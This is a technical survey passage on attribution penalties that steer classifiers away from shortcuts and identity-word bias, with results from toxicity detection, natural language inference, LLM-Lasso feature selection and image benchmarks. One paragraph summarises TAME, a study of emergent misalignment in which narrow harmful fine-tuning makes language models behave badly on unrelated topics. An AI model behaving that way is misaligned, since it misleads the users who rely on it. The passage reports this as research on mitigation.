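In text, each word is already a separate unit, so software can find "gay" with a simple search instead of a segmenter. A list of words serves as the mask. Specifying when a word should count is harder, because the name of a group can appear in a news report or in an insult.

### Penalties on listed words

Words have no values in between them, so a network has no slope with respect to a word itself. Text networks first turn each word into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers, and gradient methods work on those vectors. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used *integrated gradients*, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual sentence. If $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $t_i$ the value that a person wants it to have, their loss adds

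$$\lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

For identity words such as "gay" and "lesbian", they set the target to zero. Other words add nothing to the penalty.

Liu and Avci trained a small network to detect toxic comments, using 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Without the penalty, it gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144. On sentences generated from templates, with different identity words in the same position, the sum of the differences in false positive rates between identities fell from 2.77 to 0.01. This is good evidence that the decision rule changed, because only the identity word varies within each template.

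On ordinary comments, the penalty raised the F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flagged comments that were toxic, from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every identity word with one special token also removed the differences between identities, but lowered F1 to 0.607. With the penalty, training took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with a rougher approximation of the integral. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult.

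Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried to keep that use of context. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab. To calculate a word's attribution, they replaced it with padding and averaged the change in the hate score over versions of the text with different neighbouring words. Their penalty pushed this average towards zero for 25 group identifiers. Averaging can hide a feature that matters only in combination with another, as in the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$. That can be useful here, because a group's name may still affect the output when it appears with particular words.

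To measure false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues used 12,500 New York Times articles that contain the identifiers, and assumed that none were hateful.

| | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Identifiers deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty | 66.7% | 90.1% |

The strong penalty did as well as deletion on the news articles and about three points better on Gab, a difference roughly equal to the spread between runs. Deletion mainly made the classifier miss more hateful posts. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important to the classifier after training with the penalty.

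### Explanations that become rules

A word list applies everywhere, but a sentence can describe the circumstances in which a word matters. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, use such sentences to adapt a trained classifier to a new kind of text, for which they have no labels:

1. **Inspect.** An annotator labels a text from the new collection and looks at a heat map of the classifier's prediction. For "They prove more distressing than attractive", the classifier predicts a positive sentiment and gives "distressing" a low attribution.
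2. **Explain.** The annotator describes the pattern: X is "distressing", Y is "than", Z is "attractive", X is negative, Z is positive, and the three words follow each other directly. The annotator then adds that the attribution of X should increase.
3. **Parse.** A parser turns the description into a logical rule. It recognises 301 common expressions, such as "directly after", and annotators reword their explanations until it accepts them.
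4. **Match.** Software looks for other texts that fit the rule. Strict matching requires the same words, or the same type of word if the rule allows it, while soft matching also accepts "more depressing than entertaining".
5. **Retrain.** Each matched text gets the annotator's label and target attributions of 0 for words that should count less and 1 for words that should count more.

Soft matching gives each condition a score from 0 to 1. If a rule allows a distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ between two words and the actual distance $d$ is greater, the score is

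$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac14\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}| + 1}\right)^2,\; 0\right)$$

For example, two words that are five apart score 0.75 when the limit is two. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", the software adds their scores and subtracts 1, so scores of 0.75 and 0.9 give 0.65. That would count as a match in the sentiment experiment, where the threshold was 0.6, but not in one of the hate speech experiments, where it was 0.7.

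The loss also covers interactions between phrases. Yao and colleagues define the interaction of phrases $p$ and $q$ as the attribution of $p$ minus its attribution when $q$ is hidden. This lets an annotator ask for "failure" to count more when it describes a country, without changing its importance in other contexts.

In two experiments, Yao and colleagues adapted classifiers trained on other hate speech collections, HatEval and Stormfront, to Gab posts. Annotators wrote 34 explanations in 80 minutes for the first experiment and 40 in 94 minutes for the second. The 34 explanations strictly matched 329 texts, and about 75% of the resulting labels were correct. The table gives F1 on Gab, followed by a bias score that adds up differences in false positive rates between identity words. A lower bias score is better.

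| Classifier | Original | Penalty only | Penalty and matched labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, from HatEval | 31.4 / 124.3 | 37.5 / 55.5 | 46.1 / 15.3 |
| BERT-Large, from Stormfront | 41.9 / 17.1 | 45.7 / 0.5 | 52.2 / 10.0 |
| RoBERTa, from HatEval | 30.9 / 61.6 | 40.5 / 15.9 | 44.7 / 97.8 |
| RoBERTa, from Stormfront | 39.6 / 43.8 | 40.9 / 36.7 | 50.1 / 77.5 |

The penalty alone reduced bias in all four cases. Adding the labels brought most of the remaining gain in F1, but it left RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, more biased than the original classifier. Results on the smaller BERT-Base also suggest that the labels account for most of the gain in F1. Fine-tuning on the matched labels alone raised F1 from 29.5 to 45.1 for HatEval and from 42.1 to 49.0 for Stormfront, and adding the penalty raised these scores to 46.6 and 51.1.

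In the third experiment, 29 explanations written in 15 minutes helped a BERT-Large classifier trained on music reviews adapt to film reviews. F1 rose from 87.7 to 90.3.

Yao and colleagues also compared their method with labelling texts for the same length of time. On Gab, BERT-Large reached 46.1 and 52.2 with the explanations, and 43.3 and 48.8 with the best method trained on those labels. But the stated times probably leave out the checks that two other annotators made on every explanation, because labelling, reading heat maps and writing would take about that long by themselves. The annotators were computer science graduate students, and other people might find it harder to write sentences that the parser accepts.

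### Attention trained on written reasons

*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used ordinary explanations that needed no parser. In *natural language inference*, a classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers can often take a shortcut by guessing the answer from the hypothesis alone.

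The training data contain about 550,000 sentence pairs with reasons written by people. For a premise about a swimming dog and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the reason is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Stacey and colleagues mark the words in the pair that also appear in the reason, leaving out common words such as "a". Here they mark "dog" twice, "swims" and "sleeping", and each gets a target of 1/4. The loss adds the squared difference between these targets $d_i$ and the model's attention weights $a_{hi}$ for word $i$:

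$$\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi} - d_i)^2$$

An attention weight controls how much one position in a transformer uses information from another. The sum runs over $H$ *heads*, which are parallel sets of these weights. Supervising three heads in the last layer of BERT worked best.

Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on ordinary test pairs and from 79.36% to 80.15% on pairs that a classifier using only the hypothesis gets wrong. It also rose by 0.8 to 1.6 points on three test sets from other sources, but did not improve on a fourth, especially difficult one. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on ordinary pairs was only 0.1 points.

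As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence. Accuracy fell to 89.50%, lower than without supervision. Shuffling within each sentence doesn't change how attention is divided between premise and hypothesis, so the benefit must depend on which words the targets mark. The improvement doesn't show that the new attention weights explain the predictions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that simple averages of attention weights are unreliable as attributions.

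### Columns in a linear model

A table column is even easier to identify than a word, and a linear model makes the effect of the penalty exact. Let the model's output be $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $x_j$ is the value in column $j$. Its input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = w_j$$

for every row. If $A_{nj} = 1$ marks column $j$ as irrelevant in row $n$, the gradient penalty on this output becomes

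$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_j A_{nj}\, w_j^2 = \lambda \sum_j m_j w_j^2$$

where $m_j$ is the number of rows in which someone marked the column. This is a weighted version of *ridge regression*, which penalises the squares of a model's weights. Marking a column in half of the rows has the same effect as marking it in all of them with half the penalty.

Changing $x_j$ by any amount $\Delta$ changes the output by exactly $w_j\Delta$. If the weight is zero, the model doesn't rely on the column for any input. The explanation and the decision rule are the same, so the gradient describes large changes too, a premise that was doubtful for neural networks.

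Even so, the penalty may not do what the person wanted. Suppose that $x_1$ records asthma and $x_2$ records inhaler prescriptions, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of $\rho$. To keep the example simple, let the training outcome equal $x_1$. A person marks only the asthma column, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\big] + \lambda w_1^2$$

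For any fixed $w_1$, the best weight on inhalers is $w_2 = \rho(1 - w_1)$. Substituting this into the loss and minimising again gives

$$w_1 = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\lambda}$$

As the penalty reduces $w_1$, it raises $w_2$. With a correlation of 0.9, the weights are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Asthma weight | Inhaler weight | Change in prediction per unit of asthma, across patients |
|---|---|---|---|
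| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The last column is $w_1 + \rho w_2$, which takes into account that patients with asthma usually also have inhalers. Even with an unlimited penalty, the difference in predictions between patients with and without asthma shrinks by only 19%. If the asthma and inhaler columns were identical, even the smallest penalty would move all the weight to the inhaler column without reducing accuracy.

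The final model does not rely on the asthma column, but it still treats people with asthma differently. Someone who wrote "ignore asthma" probably wanted the model to ignore the condition and all its traces in the data, which is closer to the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues define. Penalising the inhaler column too would help in this example, but someone has to recognise that column as a proxy for asthma.

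### Penalties set by a language model

A language model would probably associate inhalers with asthma. Recent methods use such associations for a different purpose, to find columns likely to predict the outcome. *LLM-Select* (2024) found that large language models could choose useful columns without access to the training data, often about as well as the Lasso, a standard statistical method.

The Lasso penalises the absolute values of a linear model's weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, give each column its own penalty:

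$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac12\sum_i (y_i - \beta_0 - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j v_j^{\eta}\,|\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight on column $j$. A language model takes the task description and column names, sometimes with documents retrieved from a database, and outputs $v_j$, which is low for columns it rates as important. The exponent $\eta$ controls how much the result depends on these values. If one column has $v = 1$ and another has $v = 4$, their penalties are equal at $\eta = 0$, which is the ordinary Lasso, and differ by a factor of 16 at $\eta = 2$. The exponent is chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

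The main tests used gene activity to classify cancers. One dataset had 1,592 genes but only 130 lymphoma samples, and another had 1,000 genes and 1,017 lung cancer samples. The version of LLM-Lasso with retrieved documents made fewer errors than the other methods and used fewer genes. To test the effect of bad advice, Zhang and colleagues replaced 800 gene names with random strings. GPT-4o invented facts about the nonexistent genes, but LLM-Lasso remained about as accurate as the ordinary Lasso. A method that relied only on the language model's scores did worse than choosing genes at random.

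Zhang and colleagues say their method can never do worse than the ordinary Lasso, but this guarantee applies only to the cross-validation loss. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) warns that chance variation in cross-validation can make the result depend too heavily on the language model. It instead proposes using the language model's advice to set each column's prior probability of inclusion in a Bayesian model.

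Cross-validation has a more basic problem with shortcuts, because the held-out data contain them too. If a language model correctly gives the asthma column a high penalty, cross-validation tends to choose $\eta = 0$, so a step meant to guard against bad advice can also reject a correct penalty. The cancer tests don't address this problem, because their training and test sets were random splits of the same data.

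### Larger language models

Attribution penalties have been tested much less on large language models than on BERT-sized classifiers. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) still uses RoBERTa. Its method finds the quarter of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the largest attributions in each text and penalises those attributions. Nobody specifies which words are spurious, so the method may penalise attributions to sentiment words such as "excellent" as well as to hashtags.

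When trained on reviews and tested on tweets, the model had an F1 gap of 0.244, compared with 0.261 when the tokens were chosen at random. The spread between runs was about 0.02. On the other three test sets, the choice of tokens made almost no difference. Invariant risk minimisation, an established method that doesn't use attributions, had a gap of 0.238 on tweets, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

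*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a way to extend gradient penalties to language models by swapping words that appear on a list of known spurious words, in place of the small random changes such methods make to pixels. Its example is a list for classifying film reviews.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attributions in larger models to compare the words that influence a model's decision with those that influence its explanation. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 and 3.2 on question-answering data to make the two more consistent, so the training target comes from the model itself rather than from a person's statement about the task.

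*TAME* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. In medical training data, the tokens with the highest attributions were mostly words expressing unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", rather than medical terms. Masking the 40% of tokens with the highest attributions reduced the bad behaviour by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen. This shows that attributions can identify influential training text in large models, although *TAME* masks tokens instead of penalising attributions.

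The computation required is one obstacle to using such penalties on models that generate text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that finding which earlier tokens influenced a passage takes a lot of computation, and a penalty would require doing this repeatedly during training. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) still lists attribution scores as a possible training signal for future work.

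## Which explanation to constrain

The computation needed during training also limits the choice of attribution for image classifiers. Training has to work out how each weight affects the penalty. Some attributions, such as class activation maps, are computed in the forward pass, so one ordinary round of backpropagation is enough. Others are already derivatives, so the software must differentiate them again. Attributions also measure different things, so two penalties that use the same mask can push a network in different directions.

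### Slopes at one image and along a path

The input gradient is the slope of the network's output at the image itself. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) object that this slope can be zero for an important feature if the network's response has levelled off. For example, the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Its gradient at $x = 3$ is 0, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 3 raises the output from 0 to 1.

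Integrated gradients, which Liu and Avci used on toxic comments, add up the slopes on the line from a reference input $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a reference of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the attribution is $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$. In general, the attributions of all inputs add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*.

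The attribution depends on the reference image. If the reference is black, black pixels always get an attribution of zero. In Decoy MNIST, the patch on a 9 has a shade of 30 out of 255. If the slopes were equal, it would get less than an eighth of the attribution of the white patch on a 0, and a penalty would do little to discourage the shortcut for 9s.

*Expected gradients*, the method that Erion and colleagues propose, average over references drawn from the training data $D$:

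$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Integrated gradients usually take 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. Erion and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough for expected gradients, because the errors average out over many images.

Single draws also make the penalty stricter. In the example, with a reference of 0, a draw gives 3 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The draws average 1, which is the correct value, but their squares average 3. Squaring each draw therefore also penalises variance along the path, so a rise in one stretch can't cancel a fall in another. This partly closes the gap in the original penalty, which covers only the slope at the training image. However, the path between two photographs is a cross-fade in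 which the bird and the scenery change together, so it doesn't include pictures of the same bird in front of a different background.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 tests of whether an attribution finds the features that matter in synthetic data. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, mostly by small margins. Plain gradients did little better than random scores on most, but those tests depend on whether a feature raised or lowered the output, which can't be determined from a slope alone. On one test that uses only the size of the attributions, plain gradients scored 0.84, compared with 0.91 for expected gradients and 0.59 for random scores. This test is more relevant here because a penalty that pushes attributions towards zero also ignores their sign.

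They also trained classifiers on small photographs with a penalty that makes neighbouring pixels have similar attributions. With expected gradients, the classifier was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on very noisy images, but the same penalty on plain gradients did not produce a similar gain. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. The experiment tested robustness to noise rather than reliance on shortcuts, so it is only indirect evidence about masks.

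### Feature maps, regions and training influence

Class activation maps need only a first derivative, because they combine feature maps and output weights that the forward pass already uses. Grad-CAM generally needs a second derivative, but only through the layers above the feature maps. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 doesn't need one, because the network averages its last feature maps and feeds them straight into the output layer, so the Grad-CAM weights are the output weights.

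The grid is coarse, with 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, but the larger problem is that each cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 can draw on pixels from the whole image. The map therefore shows where evidence is in the network's final grid, which may not match where it is in the picture. If earlier layers carry information about the lake into the cells over the bird, the map will peak on the bird even though the lake still affects the answer.

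*Contextual decomposition* works on whole regions. For a marked region $S$, it splits the class scores into two parts, layer by layer:

$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x)$$

Here $\beta_S$ is the contribution of the region and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. In 2020, Rieger and colleagues used this decomposition to build a penalty called CDEP, which adds to the training loss the distance between $\beta_S$ and a target that a person chooses, such as zero for a hospital tag. The attribution involves no derivative. Rieger and colleagues reported that CDEP took much less computation than expected gradients, but Erion and colleagues, who developed expected gradients, attribute the difference to errors in the reimplementation of their method and say that it often trains faster than CDEP.

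*Influence functions* estimate how changing a pixel in a training image would change the trained weights. They use the mixed derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels $x$ and the weights $\theta$. Right for Better Reasons (RBR) multiplies this influence by the input gradient and penalises the square of the product on masked pixels. Because this product already contains a second derivative, minimising the penalty requires a third derivative.

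### Attention weights and attention branches

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because a transformer computes them anyway. At each position, an attention head outputs

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a vector from position $i$ and the weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. It is tempting to read $a_i$ as the importance of position $i$. Jain and Wallace argued against this in 2019, after finding that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that those alternative weights had been constructed for one input at a time, with no trained model that would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

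Under this formula, both sides can be partly right. Moving weight between two positions leaves the output unchanged if their vectors are equal ($v_1 = v_2$), but changes it if they differ. In later layers the vectors tend to resemble each other more than the original words or image patches do, because each position already contains information from the rest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first reply is less reassuring for a penalty. Training adjusts the whole model, so it can search for the combination of new attention weights and vectors that preserve the old predictions, which their reply found missing. Supervising attention can still help, as it slightly did in the natural language inference experiments by Stacey and colleagues, but the new weights are not evidence of why it helped.

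Chefer and colleagues used a more elaborate attribution in 2022 to fine-tune vision transformers with object masks. Their *relevance maps* weight each attention matrix $A$ by its gradient, keep the positive part and average over the heads, then accumulate the result $\bar{A}$ through the layers:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

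The matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so each position initially depends only on itself. The method accounts for both the mixing between positions and the effect on the class score, but it again requires the second derivative.

Convolutional networks can have attention too. The Attention Branch Network (ABN) that Petryk and colleagues used as a baseline computes a map $a$ before the last block, multiplies the activations $F$ by it and adds the product back:

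$$F' = F + a \odot F = (1 + a) \odot F$$

If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, an attention value of zero leaves the background's activations unchanged, and the map can at most double the bird's activations. Even a perfect map would therefore not stop the background from reaching the output layer.

| Attribution | What it measures | Resolution | Highest derivative in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | slope at one image | pixel | second |
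| CAM | source of the class score in the final grid | 7 × 7 on ResNet-50 | first |
| Grad-CAM | the same, with weights from gradients | 7 × 7 on ResNet-50 | second, late layers only |
| Integrated gradients | share of the change from one reference | pixel | second, at many points |
| Expected gradients | the same, averaged over references | pixel | second, at one point per step |
| Contextual decomposition | contribution of a region | any marked region | first |
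| Relevance maps | attention weighted by its effect on the score | transformer patch | second |
| Attention weights | how a layer mixes positions | word or patch | first |
| Attention branch | how much a layer amplifies each cell | feature grid | first |
| Influence functions | effect of a training pixel on the weights | pixel | third |

### Three attributions on Waterbirds

Petryk and colleagues tested three of these on Waterbirds-95%. They penalised the classifier's input gradients, its Grad-CAM map or its attention branch wherever CLIP's map was low. They took CLIP's map from either CLIP's convolutional network or its transformer. The table gives accuracy on the validation images.

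| Constrained attribution | Waterbirds, convolutional CLIP | Waterbirds, transformer CLIP | Landbirds, convolutional CLIP | Landbirds, transformer CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 85.34% | 84.21% | 89.17% | 92.28% |
| Grad-CAM | 78.95% | 83.08% | 89.92% | 91.32% |
| Attention branch | 81.95% | 83.08% | 90.25% | 90.78% |

Input gradients gave the best accuracy on waterbirds, the smaller class, with both versions of CLIP. But the validation set has only 266 waterbirds, so the 6.4-point lead over Grad-CAM with convolutional CLIP amounts to 17 birds, and the lead with transformer CLIP to three. Petryk and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, and they also used the validation images to choose their training settings.

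The order changed on the photographs of people. With convolutional CLIP, constraining input gradients led to 72.2% of women being classified correctly, compared with 66.2% for Grad-CAM. With transformer CLIP, Grad-CAM did better, with 70.2% compared with 68.6% for input gradients. Petryk and colleagues chose input gradients with convolutional CLIP because that combination was the most consistent across fairness and accuracy on the smaller class.

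Class activation maps did much better in Yang's later results on Waterbirds-100%, but that comparison changed the form of the loss as well as the attribution. The evidence on birds therefore doesn't show which attribution is best.

### Six ways of correcting the same networks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports a broader comparison that uses exact masks instead of CLIP's. It covers four penalties on irrelevant regions, the counterexamples of Teso and Kersting, and HINT, which rewards a match between the Grad-CAM map and the relevant region. The datasets were Decoy MNIST and a version of it with pictures of clothing. Every training image had a mask, and the accuracies are averages over five runs of a small convolutional network.

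| Method | Digits | Clothing | Training time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 96 s |
| Input gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 492 s |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 291 s |
| Influence penalty (RBR) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 178 s |
| Ordinary training, no decoy patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | |

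On digits, every method recovered most of the lost accuracy. On clothing, the input gradient penalty recovered all of it, while Grad-CAM and CDEP recovered about two thirds. The decoy patch is only 4 by 4 pixels, which favors full-resolution attributions, so Grad-CAM might do better against a larger shortcut such as a lake. Training with influence functions took ten times as long as ordinary training and needed extra measures to keep it stable, with no clear gain over input gradients.

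Input gradients were also the least sensitive to the penalty weight and needed only a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more. When applied to networks that had already learned the shortcut over 50 passes through the data, all the methods except CDEP and RBR restored accuracy.

One test of whether a correction carries over from one kind of explanation to another measures the share of the decoy patch where the attribution exceeds a threshold based on the average attribution. The same test was applied to coloured patches beside skin lesions in about 21,000 medical photographs, where the shortcut had not been planted.

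| Network | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Digits, input gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Digits, Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Skin, ordinary | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Skin, input gradient penalty | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Skin, Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |

The penalised attribution usually improved most, but the others improved too, so the penalties changed more than their own maps. The remaining LIME scores are hard to interpret. With the input gradient penalty, the digit network was as accurate as one trained without patches, yet LIME still highlighted a third of the patch. The measure counts any pixel above the threshold, however small its effect, so LIME may be detecting very weak influence or making errors.

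On the skin photographs, the maps improved much more than the networks' behaviour did. The coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, so the researchers tested the networks on two sets with the same malignant images, one with patches in the benign images and one without. The ordinary network scored 93.0% with patches and 88.4% without, a gap of 4.6 points. The Grad-CAM penalty removed almost all of the highlighting on the patches from the Grad-CAM map, but the gap only shrank to 3.9 points. With the input gradient penalty, the gap grew to 6.1 points. The benign images with patches may be easier for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much a network relies on the patches. Still, it should have shrunk more if the networks had stopped using them.

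### Checking the map and checking the penalty

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checking whether the map changed. Maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced maps that mostly traced edges in the image and hardly changed until the test reached the lowest layers.

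For a penalty, failing this check has a direct consequence. Let $m(x, \theta)$ be the attribution on a masked pixel. The penalty $m^2$ changes with a weight $\theta_j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial m^2}{\partial \theta_j} = 2m\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_j}$$

If the map barely responds to the upper layers, the last factor is close to zero for their weights. Training then gets almost no signal to change the part of the network that combines visual patterns into an answer, and can lower the penalty only through the early layers, for example by weakening edge detection in general. A map that passes the check avoids this problem but may still be unfaithful.

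*Typology* also tested the whole correction procedure by giving each method a mask over a small rectangle at the edge of the image that touched neither the decoy patch nor the object. Such a mask contains no useful information, so accuracy should stay about the same. With CDEP, accuracy on the digits rose by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct masks (18.2 points). CDEP's apparent gain from the person's knowledge may therefore come from something else. The penalty's weight of one million might regularise the network almost regardless of the region penalised. However, empty masks raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, which is within the spread between runs.

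With the uninformative masks, RBR instead lost 22 points on the digits and 37 on the clothing, and its results varied greatly between runs. Results with input gradients changed by 3.3 and 1.4 points, also within the spread. When the mask covered only half of the decoy patch, input gradients kept nearly all of their gain on the digits and about three quarters of it on the clothing. This is encouraging for masks from CLIP or a segmenter, which often miss part of a region.

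### Explanations of models that combine images and text

Explanation methods have an easier job if the right and wrong evidence lie in different places. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, test a harder case in which the shortcut is to ignore a spatial relation. Their images show coloured shapes on a grid, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?". They trained two copies of the same network, MDETR, on different images:

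- **Spatial model:** its training images also contain blue pentagons in the wrong places, so it has to use the words "left of".
- **Shortcut model:** every blue pentagon in its training images is left of the red circle, so counting all of them gives the right answer.

The shortcut model was perfect on images like its training images, but its accuracy fell to 49% on the spatial model's images. On sparse grids, it correctly answered only 8% of counting questions that described two reference objects by both colour and shape. It still correctly answered every question about a single kind of object, such as "Is there any red circle?", so the researchers had good evidence of what each model was doing.

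The researchers then applied explanation methods designed for images and text together. For the three methods that produce maps, they measured the share of attribution that fell on the objects needed for the answer and the map's IoU with those objects.

MultiViz gave the shortcut model and the spatial model nearly the same attribution share, about 0.44, and its IoU was mostly below 0.10. DIME spread its attributions widely, with an IoU of about 0.20. MultiSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, located objects much better, but it gave the shortcut model a higher attribution share (0.689) than the spatial model (0.616).

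This last result may not be the failure that Belsare and colleagues consider it. In the shortcut model's own images, all the blue pentagons are correct targets, so a faithful map of a model that merely counts them should highlight the right objects. They also fault MultiSHAP for highlighting blue pentagons on the wrong side in the spatial model's images, but the spatial model has to locate those pentagons to exclude them, and moving one across the circle would change the answer.

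Two other methods, EMAP and InterSHAP, each give a single score for how much a prediction depends on combining image and text. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to this interaction. Belsare and colleagues call this a hallucination, although matching the words "blue pentagon" to shapes in a picture does combine image and text. The scores on the spatial model are harder to defend. As the number of reference objects rose from one to three, the questions required more combining, but EMAP's score fell from 0.821 to 0.673 and InterSHAP's fell from 0.921 to 0.629.

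The benchmark doesn't include Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or attention weights, so it can't be used to rank the attributions that people use in penalties. Its shortcut would also be difficult for these methods to detect. Both models have to find the blue pentagons and differ mainly in how they process the words "left of", so even an exact map over the image might look similar for both.

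## How the penalty is written, weighted and scheduled

Choosing a mask and an attribution still leaves open how to score the mismatch between them. Take a picture with four cells: a duck's head, its body, some water inside the box that an annotator drew around the duck, and the open lake outside the box. The mask is 1 on the three cells in the box and 0 on the lake. Three classifiers might produce these attribution maps, scaled so that the largest value is 1:

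| Map | Head | Body | Water in the box | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The leaky map has a quarter of its attribution on the lake. The narrow map is mostly on the head, and the full map fills the box, including the water.

### Seven losses on four cells

$A_i$ is the attribution of cell $i$, and $M_i$ is its mask value. The KL divergence in the last row compares the distributions $P$ and $Q$, which are the mask and the map, each divided by its sum.

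| Loss | Formula | Leaky | Narrow | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 outside the mask | $\sum_i (1-M_i)\lvert A_i\rvert$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 outside the mask | $\sum_i (1-M_i)A_i^2$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | $-\sum_i M_iA_i^+ / \sum_i A_i^+$ | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| L1 on the whole map | average of $\lvert M_i - A_i^+\rvert$ | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy inside the mask | average of $-\log A_i^+$ where $M_i = 1$ | 1.07 | 1.54 | 0 |
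| Ranking | total gap over pairs in the wrong order | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$ | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0 |

The plus sign means that negative attributions count as zero. The ranking row assumes that a person ranks every cell in the box as more important than the lake. HINT (Selvaraju et al., 2019) likewise ranks regions by how important people found them and penalises the network for ranking them differently.

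A good classifier might produce the narrow map, since a duck's head can be enough to recognise the duck. The outside penalties, the energy loss and the ranking loss don't penalise this map. The L1 loss on the whole map and the KL divergence are only slightly lower for it than for the leaky map, because they favour attribution spread over the whole box. Cross-entropy inside the mask is higher for the narrow map than for the leaky map, and doesn't penalise attribution on the lake at all.

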